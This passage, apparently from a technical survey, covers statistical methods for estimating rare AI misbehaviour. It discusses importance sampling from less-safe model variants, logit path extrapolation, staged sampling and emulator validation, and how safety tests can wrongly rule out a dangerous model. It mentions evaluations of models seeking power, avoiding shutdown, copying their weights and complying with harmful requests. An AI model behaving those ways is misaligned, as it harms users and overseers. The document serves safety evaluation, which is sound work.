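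The experiment closest to measuring misbehaviour used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. The prompts were 100,000 different sets of instructions for an AI assistant. On questions where no instructions in the evaluation had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the average error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. A model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does as an agent.

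Jones and colleagues give no interval for any forecast, so an evaluator can't tell how large the error might be, either from sampling or from assuming the wrong tail. One of their results helps to separate the two. They also forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability would exceed a threshold, such as 50%, for each of 1,000 random evaluation sets. Individual forecasts were off by 0.80 orders of magnitude on average. Averaging the forecasts over all the sets, which removes most of the sampling error, reduced the error to 0.38. For the log-normal method, averaging reduced the error only from 3.66 to 3.45, so nearly all of its error came from assuming the wrong tail.

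Sampling error is large because the estimate depends heavily on a few prompts. The highest score in a sample of 1,000 prompts serves as an estimate of the score that one prompt in 1,000 exceeds. But there is a 10% chance that the true share of prompts exceeding that highest score is either more than one in 330 or less than one in 20,000.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses the error in more detail. With ten scores in the fit, sampling noise tends to make the forecast slightly too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low, and it is too low if risk rises faster than the line. The worst case is a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation lacks. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. An evaluation of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, and a line fitted to the other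 prompts could not predict the hundred or so that would appear in a deployment of ten billion.

Jones and colleagues found such underestimates in practice. On real user prompts labelled "toxic", they forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, even though the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same collection. Their 34% figure is therefore not a safe guide to how often the method underestimates on other prompts.

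Schwarzer and Niekum reduce the forecasting error by fine-tuning the model until its worst cases are easier to forecast. This cut the squared error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but typically by a factor of only about 3 on the toxic prompts. An evaluator who can't retrain the target model can't reduce the error this way.

### Sampling from a less safe variant

Developers often have versions of a model with less safety training, in which behaviour that is rare in the target model is common. An evaluator can use such a variant for *importance sampling*. The evaluator samples outputs from the variant and weights each harmful one by the probability that the target would write it divided by the probability that the variant would.

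Suppose the variant misbehaves in half of its outputs, and the target is 5,000 times less likely to write each of the misbehaving outputs. The estimated rate for the target is then 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. The evaluator gets about 250 examples of misbehaviour from 500 outputs of the variant, whereas 500 outputs of the target would probably contain none.

Angell and colleagues tested this on five open-weight models. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and it reduced the number of samples more for sycophancy, which was rarer.

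Importance sampling assumes no particular shape for the tail and gives the right answer on average, but its weights can vary enormously. If the two models' probabilities differ by 2% per token, all in the same direction, the weight of a 500-token output differs from 1 by a factor of about 20,000. A few outputs may then dominate the estimate. The researchers reduced this variation by keeping the variant close to the target, but they tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. The method would be much harder to apply to an agent's run of many thousands of tokens.

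The estimates were checked against direct counts from 10,000 samples. If ten of those samples show the misbehaviour, the 95% confidence interval for its rate is roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. This interval accounts only for sampling error in the direct count, not for mistakes by the language model that judged the outputs.

*Logit path extrapolation*, a method from 2026, uses a series of models between the variant and the target. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a raw score, or logit, and then converts the scores to probabilities. The method mixes the two models' scores:

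z(α) = (1 − α) · z_variant + α · z_original

The mixture is the less safe variant at α = 0 and the original model at α = 1. A program chooses a token from the mixture, recalculates both models' scores with that token included, and repeats. The evaluator measures how often the mixture misbehaves at values of α where misbehaviour is common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to α = 1.

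A simplified case, in which the model makes a single choice between refusing and complying, shows why the line might be straight. In the original model, the score for refusing is 10 higher, so it complies about once in 22,000 attempts. In the variant, the score for complying is 2 higher, so it complies 88% of the time. Each increase of 0.1 in α raises the score for refusing by 1.2 relative to the score for complying. Once the score for refusing is well ahead, each step multiplies the compliance rate by about 0.3, so the rate follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Near the variant, the line has to bend because the rate can't exceed 100%, so the method fits only rates below 50%.

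A real reply involves hundreds of choices, so the relation is not guaranteed to be linear. The developers found it approximately linear for Qwen 3 4B and a variant that no longer tended to refuse, but they warn that this may not hold elsewhere.

The procedure starts near the original model and moves toward the variant in steps of 0.05, with ten runs at each step, until at least half of the replies comply. It then moves back toward the original model, with up to 100 runs per step, and stops when a step produces no compliant replies.

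Suppose an evaluator runs 100 attempts at each of three steps and sees 32 cases of misbehaviour at α = 0.5, 10 at 0.6 and 3 at 0.7. The fitted line gives a rate of about one in 1,150 at α = 1. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 11,500 direct runs to expect ten cases. But if the last step had produced one case instead of three, the estimate would have been about one in 15,000. If the true rate at that step is 3%, the chance of seeing exactly one case is 15%.

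In its developers' test, logit path extrapolation ranked prompts by risk as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer runs. The developers took harmful requests that the model had never complied with in 100 attempts, and split them into those it complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts and those it never did. They then measured how often each method gave a higher estimate to a request from the first group than to one from the second. The method would have scored the same if all its estimates had been 100 times too low, so the test doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate enough to compare with a danger threshold.

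It also did better than importance sampling in this test, but the test used the variant without tuning, whereas Angell and colleagues had tuned theirs to reduce the variation in the weights.

The line can also bend near the original model, where it matters most. Suppose a misbehaviour has two causes. Safety training suppresses the first, which produces the misbehaviour in 10% of runs at α = 0.5 and becomes ten times rarer with every further step of 0.1, reaching one in a million at α = 1. The second is unaffected by safety training and produces it once in 10,000 runs at every α. A few hundred runs would show almost only the first cause, and the line would predict a rate of one in a million, when the true rate is about 100 times higher. Whenever a behaviour has several causes that fade at different speeds, the curve flattens toward the original model and a straight line gives too low an estimate.

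The developers publish no interval for individual estimates. An evaluator could calculate one from the scatter around the fitted line, but it would cover only sampling error. To check the form of the line, the evaluator would need to run the original model many times on at least a few prompts.

Both methods need access to the target's token probabilities and a variant of the target in which the behaviour is common. A developer has such variants for refusals, but might not have one for a behaviour like sabotage during long tasks.

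Some methods estimate the rate for one prompt at a time, and that rate can be very sensitive to wording. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword each of 309 requests in 25 ways, without aiming to defeat the safety training. For one request, rewording raised the probability of a harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B from about one in eight million to 28%. If 999 prompts in 1,000 had the lower rate and one had the higher, the average would be 0.028%, nearly all of it from that one prompt. An evaluator therefore needs estimates for many prompts from a realistic mix.

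The forecasts of Jones and colleagues could also improve if they used such estimates instead of the probability of one fixed answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes this change using estimates from another method. Angell and colleagues tried it with estimates from their own method, using 30% of the 7,725 rewritten requests as an evaluation set to predict the worst case among the rest, the deployment set. The predictions were close, but the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and if the split was random, both sets would have contained versions of nearly every original request.

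### Splitting a rare event into stages

Engineers have long used *subset simulation* to estimate the chance that a structure will fail. The technique reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models in a method called RARETRAP. RARETRAP needs only prompts and replies, so it works on models that outsiders can access only through a company's interface.

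Let F be the rare event, and let F₁, F₂ and so on be milder events, each of which contains the next. Then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | Fₘ₋₁)

where P(F₂ | F₁) is the probability of F₂ among cases in which F₁ has occurred, and m is the number of stages.

Suppose F is a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes a lot of computing. The evaluator runs 1,000 random prompts and finds that the longest tenth of the replies exceed 600 tokens, so the first factor is 0.1. The program then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts behind those replies. It keeps a change only if the new reply also exceeds 600 tokens, and continues until it has 1,000 prompts of this kind. A tenth of their replies exceed 1,200 tokens, so the second factor is also 0.1. After another round of changes, 300 of 1,000 replies reach 20,000 tokens. The estimate is

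0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003

This takes 2,800 runs, because each later stage reuses 100 prompts from the one before. If the prompts within each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 14% of the estimate, against 34% for 2,800 direct runs. The advantage grows quickly as events become rarer. For an event with a probability of three in a million, five stages at 0.1 and a last one at 0.3 would take 5,500 runs, while direct sampling would need about seven million for the same precision.

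The real error is larger because each changed prompt resembles the one it came from. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) repeats the method 100 times on an engineering problem with a known failure probability of 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰. The estimates averaged 1.18 × 10⁻¹⁰, close to the true value, but their standard deviation was 74% of that average. An evaluator who runs the method only once should allow for an error of that size when estimating probabilities this small.

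Staged sampling assumes that the milder events lead toward the severe one, although it doesn't fit a curve to the tail. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) says the intermediate regions must gradually take the shape of the final one, and *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) constructs counterexamples that show the method's limits. For a language model, the endless replies might come from odd prompts whose close neighbours all get short answers. The early stages would favour prompts that ask for long essays, and the program might never find the odd ones. The estimate would then be too low, and several runs could give similar results.

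The method also needs milder events, which limits the behaviours it suits. Eshra and colleagues studied very long replies and very repetitive ones, both of which come in degrees. Deception would need a score for how close a reply comes to deceiving, and the estimate would depend on that score rising before the model deceives.

RARETRAP draws 200 random numbers and uses a small language model's internal representation of tokens to turn them into a 40-token prompt, which the target then answers. The small model thus defines which prompts the evaluator draws from and how likely each one is. RARETRAP calls this model a surrogate, but it is not a surrogate predictor, because it doesn't imitate the target or estimate its result.

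Changing the small model changes the prompts and therefore the rate. The table shows some of the estimates made with each target's own token representation and with Qwen3-0.6B's.

| Target | Behaviour | Target's own representation | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | Very long replies | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Very long replies | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Very long replies | 0.39% | 1.6% |
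| Qwen3-14B | Heavy repetition | 0.04% | 0.61% |

Neither choice gives consistently higher rates, and all of these figures are correct, each for a different set of prompts. Eshra and colleagues say that the results don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. The prompts are probably very unlike real ones, since Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of them for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases. In each, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval of the direct count. Those intervals cover sampling error in the direct counts but not the choice of prompts. The agreement supports the staged method only at rates common enough to count directly, and the researchers limit their claims about accuracy to that range. Their rarest estimates for frontier models, such as one in 3,000 for very long replies from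 Claude Sonnet 4.6, depend on the method working as it did in the four cases.

The rates are still useful for comparing targets when the small model is held fixed. On the prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, the share of replies that were very long ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning across the ten open-weight targets. A developer could run the same prompts on each new version of a model and investigate any sharp rise, but a low rate would not be evidence that the behaviour is rare in actual use.

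## Checking a predictor as emulators of computer simulations are checked

Few of the predictors described so far come with an error range that anyone has checked. Emulators of computer simulations include an uncertainty estimate, and statisticians have worked out how to test whether it is about right.

### How a Gaussian process emulator predicts

*Understanding hormonal crosstalk in Arabidopsis root development via Emulation and History Matching* (Jackson, Vernon and colleagues, 2018) explains emulators with the function 0.1x + cos(x), for x between 0 and about 11.5. It treats the function as if it were a slow simulation that can be run at only eight values of x.

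Before any runs, their emulator expects an output of 0 everywhere, with a variance σ² of 0.5. It also assumes that nearby inputs give similar outputs. The correlation between the outputs at x and x′ is

exp(−((x − x′)/θ)²)

where θ, the correlation length, is 1.5. Outputs at inputs 0.75 apart have a correlation of 0.78, and those 3 apart have a correlation of only 0.02.

Suppose the only run so far is at x = 0, where the output is 1. The prediction at x = 0.75 is the correlation times that output, or 0.78, and the true value is 0.81. The variance falls from σ² to σ²(1 − 0.78²), so the standard deviation drops from 0.71 to 0.44.

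With several runs, the predictive mean and variance are

m(x) = t(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ y

v(x) = σ² (1 − t(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ t(x))

Here y lists the outputs of the completed runs, t(x) lists the correlations between x and each run, and A is the table of correlations among the runs. Multiplying by the inverse of A keeps the emulator from counting two neighbouring runs as separate evidence. The mean is a weighted sum of the known outputs. If the eight runs are evenly spaced, the prediction at x = 5.76 weights the two nearest runs by 0.60 each, the next two by −0.13 each, and the others by very little. The prediction is 1.40 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the true value is 1.44.

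Jackson and colleagues extend their intervals three standard deviations on either side of the mean, because at least 95% of any continuous distribution with a single peak lies within that range. For a normal distribution, two standard deviations are enough.

Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, use a version that also fits a trend and applies the formulas to the residuals. They estimate the trend, σ² and θ from the runs. Any of these estimates can be wrong, and each kind of mistake tends to produce its own pattern in the prediction errors.

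### New runs, standardised errors and coverage

An emulator of a noise-free simulation exactly reproduces the runs it was built on, so those runs can't reveal a fault. Bastos and O'Hagan therefore compare the emulator with new runs spread over the whole region where they intend to use it.

Nobody knows how many new runs are enough. mogp-emulator's *Discussion*, part of the documentation for an emulation program, tentatively suggests at least three per input variable. It recommends placing some close to the original runs, where the emulator's predictions are least uncertain, and others far from them. Baker and colleagues suggest ten settings per input, which matches the rule of ten runs per input for building emulators. *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment* (Loeppky, Sacks and Welch, 2008) supports that rule with theory and evidence.

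For each new run, the evaluator calculates a standardised error:

e = (y − m) / √v

Bastos and O'Hagan treat a standardized error with an absolute value above 2 as a sign of conflict between the emulator and the simulation. In a large set, a few errors will be this large by chance, so mogp-emulator's *Procedure* advises looking for absolute values above 3 or for patterns among the large errors.

Very small standardised errors are also a sign of trouble. If we test the emulator of 0.1x + cos(x) halfway between each pair of neighbouring runs, the largest of the seven standardised errors is 0.7 and the other six are 0.2 or less, so the intervals are much too wide. Jackson and colleagues made them wide for illustration, but a safety evaluator with such intervals could hardly ever rule anything out.

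The next step is to check the coverage of the 95% intervals. Even when coverage is close to 95% overall, the intervals may be too wide in one region and too narrow in another.

### Errors that move together

An emulator that predicts too low at one setting will probably predict too low at neighbouring settings too. It states how strongly it expects its errors to be correlated, and the *Mahalanobis distance* tests the whole set of errors against that claim:

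D = (y − m)ᵀ V⁻¹ (y − m)

The matrix V holds the predicted variances and the covariances between errors. If the emulator is right, D should be close to the number of new runs. For two standardised errors with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

D = (e₁² − 2ρe₁e₂ + e₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose ρ is 0.9. If both errors are 1.5, D is 2.4, close to the expected 2. If the errors are 1.5 and −1.5, D is 45. Neither error is large, but D is high because outputs this strongly correlated should usually have errors of the same sign.

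Bastos and O'Hagan give an example in which only the Mahalanobis distance reveals the fault. They built an emulator of a two-input function from 20 runs and tested it on 25 more. The squared standardised errors added up to 24.4, close to the expected 25, and 23 of the 25 outputs fell inside their 95% intervals. But the Mahalanobis distance was 70.4, against an expected 25 with a standard deviation of 12.4. The emulator's assumption about smoothness was wrong, because the function changes sharply where its first input is small.

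*Multivariate emulation of computer simulators* (Overstall and Woods, 2015) reports a similar failure in emulating a simulation of disaster relief in Sicily that predicts casualties on each of five days. One emulator's 95% intervals covered 95.8% of the outputs, but it failed a joint test that extends the Mahalanobis distance to several outputs. Adding a small noise term repaired the emulator. A predictor with correct uncertainty estimates can still be too inaccurate to use. A simple regression emulator passed the joint test with 95.3% coverage, but its typical error was 989 casualties, compared with 363 for the repaired emulator.

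A predictor of AI test results is likely to have correlated errors as well. If it underestimates a model's general ability, it will probably underestimate most of that model's scores. Suppose all ten predicted scores for a new model are 1.5 standard deviations too low. Every true score is inside its 95% interval, so coverage is 100%. If the errors are expected to be independent, D is 22.5, and the chance of a value that high is about 1%. If every pair of errors is expected to have a correlation of 0.9, D is only 2.5, because the ten errors are close to a single moderate error repeated ten times. The evaluator can tell these cases apart only if the predictor's output includes the expected correlations between its errors, which a list of separate intervals doesn't.

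### Plots that locate the fault

When a check fails, Bastos and O'Hagan plot the standardised errors against the predictions and against each input. They also convert the errors into uncorrelated ones, each linked to one run, and plot those in order of the emulator's uncertainty. The table lists the main patterns and what to do about them.

| Pattern in the errors | Likely fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
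| One large error on its own | A local problem | Make a few more runs nearby |
| Large errors with the same sign in one region | The wrong trend | Change the form of the trend |
| Large errors close to the original runs | θ is too long | Add runs close to existing ones and estimate θ again |
| Errors more spread out in one region | The output varies more there | Transform the output or allow a different variance |
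| Large errors with no pattern | σ² is too small | Estimate σ² again with more runs |
| Very small errors with no pattern | σ² is too large | Estimate σ² again with more runs |

Bastos and O'Hagan warn that these faults interact, so a pattern suggests a cause without proving it. They tested an emulator of a simulation of how plants reflect light against 100 new runs. Only 80 of the outputs fell inside the emulator's 95% intervals, and the Mahalanobis distance was 750. Plots showed that the output behaved differently once one input passed 700. Bastos and O'Hagan fitted a curved trend for that input, took logarithms of the output and added 50 of the new runs to the emulator. When they tested it on the other 50, 94% of the outputs fell inside their intervals and the distance was 63.9, against an expected 50.

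Once an evaluator has used validation runs to repair a predictor, those runs can no longer test it. mogp-emulator recommends adding them to the original data, rebuilding the emulator and collecting new runs to check it. Even an emulator that passes may show problems later.

The developer with the cyber range would plot inputs including each model's average benchmark score, release date, developer and harness. If the curve were too low for every model that used a newer harness, for example, the developer would need to add a separate term for the harness. Widening every interval might cover the errors, but the curve would still be too low for those models.

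### Why random simulations need repeated runs

The checks also work on noisy data if the evaluator includes the noise in the expected error. In *Inference for spatial processes using imperfect data from measurements and numerical simulations*, Youngman and Stephenson (2017) applied them to a model that corrects simulated wind speeds in European storms. They withheld 30 real measurements of one storm and allowed for a measurement error of 3 metres per second. The withheld measurements were consistent with the predictions.

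But noise can also hide a fault in an emulator. Baker and colleagues built an emulator of a random simulation whose average output rises and falls several times as its input increases. The emulator modeled these ups and downs as extra noise instead of as changes in the average. Its total uncertainty was large enough to contain nearly every individual output, so the standard checks on 50 new runs showed almost nothing wrong.

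A predictor of test results can fail the same way. Suppose it gives a model a 50% chance on each of 70 hacking tasks, but the model always solves half of the tasks and always fails the others. With one attempt per task, the model solves 35 of the 70, as predicted. With five attempts per task, it solves each task either all five times or never. If the chances were really 50%, that would happen on only about one task in sixteen.

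Baker and colleagues therefore divide the same 50 runs into five repeats at each of ten settings, and check the mean and the variance separately. If the emulator's mean M is right and there are r repeats with average ȳ and standard deviation S, then

(ȳ − M)√r / S

follows a t distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. They also allow for the emulator's own uncertainty about M. Two of the ten averages fell outside their 95% ranges, one of them so far outside that chance was a poor explanation.

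For the variance, they compare S² with the emulator's estimate of the noise, σ²:

(r − 1)S² / σ²

This should follow a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. Nine of the ten comparisons suggested that the emulator had overestimated the noise. Because no estimate is exact, the test would reject every emulator given enough repeats, so Baker and colleagues accept a standard deviation within 20% of the true value.

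An emulator of a hospital's energy use under random weather had the opposite fault. With four runs at each of 50 settings, only one of the 50 averages fell outside the emulator's 95% range, about what chance would produce. But eight of the 50 variances were much higher than the emulator had predicted. It could therefore still be used to estimate average energy use, but not to plan for extreme weeks.

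On a pass-or-fail task with independent attempts, the success rate determines the variance, so a predictor that gets the rate right also gets the variance right. Checking the variance separately is more useful for scores such as the number of steps completed in a 32-step attack. A model that completes 16 steps every time has the same average score as one that completes all 32 half the time and none otherwise, but only the second ever finishes the attack.

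### How noise distorts the coverage of a predictor

If a model's true success rate is 50%, the average of 20 runs has a standard error of 11 percentage points. A predictor that gave exactly 50% would therefore appear to be off by about 9 points on average, even though its prediction was correct.

Suppose a predictor's real errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, so its correct 95% interval is about 16 points either side of the prediction. A 20-run average has a standard error of 11.2 points, so the gap between the prediction and the average has a standard deviation of √(8² + 11.2²), or 13.7 points. Only about 75% of the averages would fall inside the interval, and an evaluator who forgot the noise in the averages would conclude that the interval was far too narrow. A fair comparison needs an interval of about 27 points either side, but a check with an interval that wide would rarely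 detect a moderate error. With 100 runs per model, the standard error falls to 5 points and the interval needed falls to about 18 points either side.

### What ten models can show

Suppose a predictor gives 95% prediction intervals and its errors on different models are independent. If the intervals really have 95% coverage, the chance that the results for three or more of ten models fall outside them is 1.2%, so three misses are strong evidence that the intervals are too narrow.

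A run without misses proves much less. If coverage were 74%, the chance of ten hits in a row would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. Ten hits in ten therefore show, at 95% confidence, only that coverage exceeds 74%. It takes 29 hits without a miss to show that coverage exceeds 90%, and 59 to show that it exceeds 95%.

The test is also unlikely to detect a serious fault. If true coverage were 80%, an evaluator who rejected the predictor after three misses would reject it only 32% of the time.

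False rule-outs are even harder to exclude. Suppose a predictor has placed ten past models safely below the danger threshold, and all ten scored below it on the real test. The predictor's rate of false rule-outs could still be as high as 26%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as running the test, the rate must be below 1%, and showing that from past results alone would take 299 correct rule-outs and no false ones. No frontier safety test has been run on nearly that many models, so an evaluator who claims a rate below 1% is relying on an assumed distribution of errors, such as the normal distribution.

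### History matching and its counterpart of a false rule-out

Emulator users face a similar problem in *history matching*, which finds input settings that could make a simulation agree with a real observation. They use the emulator to discard settings that almost certainly wouldn't match, run the simulation at some of the rest, build a better emulator for the remaining settings, and repeat. Jackson and colleagues applied the method to a model of plant hormones with 31 inputs. After matching the first 22 observations, they had kept less than a millionth of the original input space.

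The decision to discard a setting depends on its *implausibility*:

I(x) = |m(x) − z| / √(v(x) + σₒ² + σ_d²)

Here z is the observation, σₒ² is the variance of its measurement error, and σ_d² allows for discrepancy between the simulation and reality. The usual rule is to discard settings where I is above 3.

In the 0.1x + cos(x) example, Jackson and colleagues take an observation of −0.3 with a measurement error of 0.05 and no discrepancy. If the eight runs are evenly spaced, I is 6.6 at x = 5.76, so they would discard that setting. At x = 9.05 the emulator predicts −0.04 and I is 1.0, so they would keep it. The function's true value there is −0.03, more than five measurement errors from the observation. Keeping that setting is harmless because a later round of runs can remove it.

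Discarding a setting that matches the observation is worse than keeping one that doesn't, because nobody will run the simulation there again. Iskauskas, Vernon and colleagues (2022), in *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package*, describe a check for this mistake. For each validation run, they calculate the implausibility from both the emulator's prediction and the simulation's actual output, then look for settings that only the emulator's implausibility would rule out. In an example with a small epidemic model, they found no such settings among 60 validation runs.

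This misclassification corresponds to a false rule-out. A developer can look for false rule-outs by applying its rule for skipping the cyber range to earlier models whose real scores it knows. Suppose it skips the range whenever the prediction plus two standard deviations is below 50%. If the prediction for an earlier model is 30% and the standard deviation is 8 points, the total is 46%, so the developer would have skipped the test. If that model's real score was 55%, skipping the test would have been a false rule-out.

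*Emulator diagnostics*, a tutorial for the hmer package, suggests raising the emulator's standard deviation by 10% at a time until no misclassifications remain. Three increases would bring the developer's standard deviation to 10.6 points and the upper limit to 51%, so the developer would have run the test. But this adjustment only widens the predictor's range enough to catch one known mistake. The tutorial also warns that an automatic procedure like this doesn't check for systematic underestimates.

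The tolerance for mistakes also has to be stricter for safety tests. The tutorial treats misclassifications as alarming once they reach 5% of the validation points. Iskauskas and colleagues add that a misclassification matters only if every other output would have kept the setting, since otherwise the setting would be discarded anyway. A safety evaluator can't make that exception, because a model that is dangerous on one test is dangerous even if it does badly on all the others.

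A flawed predictor can also pass the check if the validation runs come from the wrong region of inputs. A CRAN guide to the R package hmer describes emulators built only from a region where the output stays on one side of the target. Their uncertainty is low and their diagnostics can look fine, but they can't produce the target value, even though the full simulation can. A cyber-range predictor built and checked only on models that failed the range would have the same defect.

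### A validation checklist for a safety test

A validation set with many tasks per model looks larger than it is. Suppose an evaluator checks a predictor on five models with 70 tasks each, for 350 predictions. If the errors on any two tasks from the same model have a correlation of 0.3, each model's 70 tasks provide as much information about the average error as 70 / (1 + 69 × 0.3), or about three, independent tasks would. For a predictor meant for new models, the number of models in the validation set, here five, matters most.

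1. Hold out whole models. If some of a model's tasks help to fit the predictor, its other tasks don't test how well the predictor handles a new model.
2. Include models that scored above the danger threshold. A false rule-out can't occur without one, so if no such model exists, the check can't show that the predictor would recognise a dangerous model.
3. Repeat the real test until its noise is no larger than the error the predictor claims. For a claimed error of 8 points and a success rate near 50%, that takes about 40 runs per model.
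4. Add the remaining noise to the intervals before counting hits and misses.
5. Plot the errors with their signs against benchmark average, release date, developer and harness.
6. Apply the exact rule for skipping the test to every held-out model, and investigate each false rule-out individually.
7. After any repair, check the predictor on models that played no part in it.
8. Report the number of models next to the coverage, with its lower confidence limit.

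## Measuring error on models stronger than those already tested

Holding out whole models is not enough if the evaluator picks them at random. Suppose the developer with the cyber range holds out five of its twenty source models and fits its curve to the other fifteen. Each held-out model has only a 1 in 16 chance of being stronger than all fifteen, so the check almost entirely measures interpolation error. The next flagship model will probably be stronger than all twenty, and the curve's error on that model could be much larger.

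### Eleven methods on similar and stronger targets

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measured how much larger the error is for models stronger than those already tested in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025). They collected the results of at least 84 models on every question in each of 19 benchmarks, then tested eleven methods of estimating a model's full score from 50 questions. Each method could use the full results of a set of source models. For interpolation, they chose a random three quarters of the models as source models and predicted the scores of the rest. For extrapolation, they used the weakest half as source models and predicted the scores of the strongest 30%. The table shows the average gap between estimated and actual scores, in points.

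| Method | Similar targets, 50 questions | Stronger targets, 50 questions | Stronger targets, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Lasso, a regression that picks its own questions | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Questions and weights optimised together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
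| Missing answers filled in from a few factors | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Item response theory combined with Anchor Points | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Regression on a random sample had about 2 points less error than the plain average when the target models resembled the source models, but 9 points more when the targets were stronger. Only AIPW, which uses the source models' results to correct for an unlucky draw of questions, remained more accurate than the plain average. It was more accurate on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but the average improvement was only 0.6 points. Doubling the random sample from 50 to 100 questions helped more, reducing the error to 3.1 points.

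Zhang and colleagues write that doubling the random sample also beats every other method in interpolation, but in their own averages the doubled sample had a gap of 3.3 points there, while regression with 50 questions had a smaller gap of 2.9.

Extra questions barely reduced the regression's error on stronger targets. With 200 questions its gap was still 11.1 points, so most of the error wasn't sampling noise. One cause is that the regression gives a weight of zero to any question every source model failed, so its prediction doesn't rise when a stronger target solves that question. The methods that stayed most accurate on stronger targets rely mainly on the target's own answers.

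Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found the same weakness in their own method, which selects informative questions and fits a regression that also accounts for pairs of questions. They tested it on seven benchmarks from a public leaderboard, with 30 source models and a tenth of the questions. Its average error on targets similar to the source models was 1.5 points, the lowest of any method they tried. When they drew the source models from the weakest half and predicted the strongest 30%, its error rose to 10.5 points. In that test, AIPW had an error of 2.9 points and the plain average 3.1, with overlapping 95% intervals, and every other method did worse than the plain average.

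Including somewhat stronger source models helped only a little. With source models from the weakest 70%, the regression's error was still 7.6 points. The regression also ranked stronger targets less accurately, putting 24% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 8% for similar targets. The plain average put 12% of the stronger pairs in the wrong order.

Bowyer and colleagues used leaderboard data that Zhang and colleagues had already processed, so their result is stronger evidence about new methods than about new benchmarks. They also tested holding out whole model families instead of the strongest models, and their regression was still generally the best method. Prediction seems to be less of a problem for models from an unfamiliar developer than for those with an unfamiliar level of ability.

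Bowyer and colleagues note that their method tends to predict too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. Predicting too low for a strong model can lead to a false rule-out. Both studies used separate questions with quick answers, and gave each method some of the target's own results. A method that predicts performance on a ten-hour network attack without ever running the target has less information, so I expect its errors to be larger.

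### Measuring how similar the target is

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether similarity between models explains the errors. For a target and one source model, their measure is

(c − e) / (1 − e)

Here c is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected if their successes were independent. They average this over all the source models.

Suppose the target answers 80% of the questions correctly and a source model 60%. By chance they would both be right on 48% and both wrong on 8%, so e, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.56. If they actually agree on 70%, the similarity is 0.14 / 0.44, or 0.32.

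A target model that is far more accurate than the source models can't score highly on this similarity measure. If the target answers 95% of the questions correctly and a source model answers 40% correctly, they can agree on at most 45% of the questions, even if the target solves everything the source model solves. Their similarity can then be at most 0.07.

Less similar targets tended to have larger estimation errors, after adjustment for scores near 50% being harder to estimate. For regression on a random sample, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. AIPW's error also tended to grow as similarity fell, while the plain average's error showed no clear pattern. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, AIPW with 50 questions was more accurate overall than the plain average of 100, but less accurate on the least similar models.

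Measuring similarity exactly requires the target's results on the whole test. An evaluator trying to avoid running the whole test can only estimate similarity from the questions the target has already answered. A low estimate is a good reason to distrust the regression, but the correlations are too weak to convert the estimate into an error range.

### Why stated uncertainty fails outside the source range

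An emulator calculates its own variance as σ²(1 − tᵀA⁻¹t). The outputs of the simulation runs affect this variance only through the estimates of σ² and the correlation length. Far from every run, the correlations in t fall to zero and the variance returns to σ², which describes how much the output varied across those runs.

Jackson and colleagues emulated the function 0.1x + cos(x) from eight runs between x = 0 and about 11.5. Beyond that range, their emulator can understate its error because it assumes the function has no trend, when it actually has a slow upward one. At x = 20 the emulator would predict 0 with a standard deviation of 0.71, but the true value is 2.41, more than three standard deviations away. At x = 30 the prediction and standard deviation would be the same, but the true value is 3.15.

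Adding a trend moves the problem to the choice of trend. Connell, Billig and Phillips (2022), in *Does Bayesian Model Averaging improve polynomial extrapolations?*, tested this with functions they knew exactly. One was

g(x) = (1/2 + tan(πx/2))²

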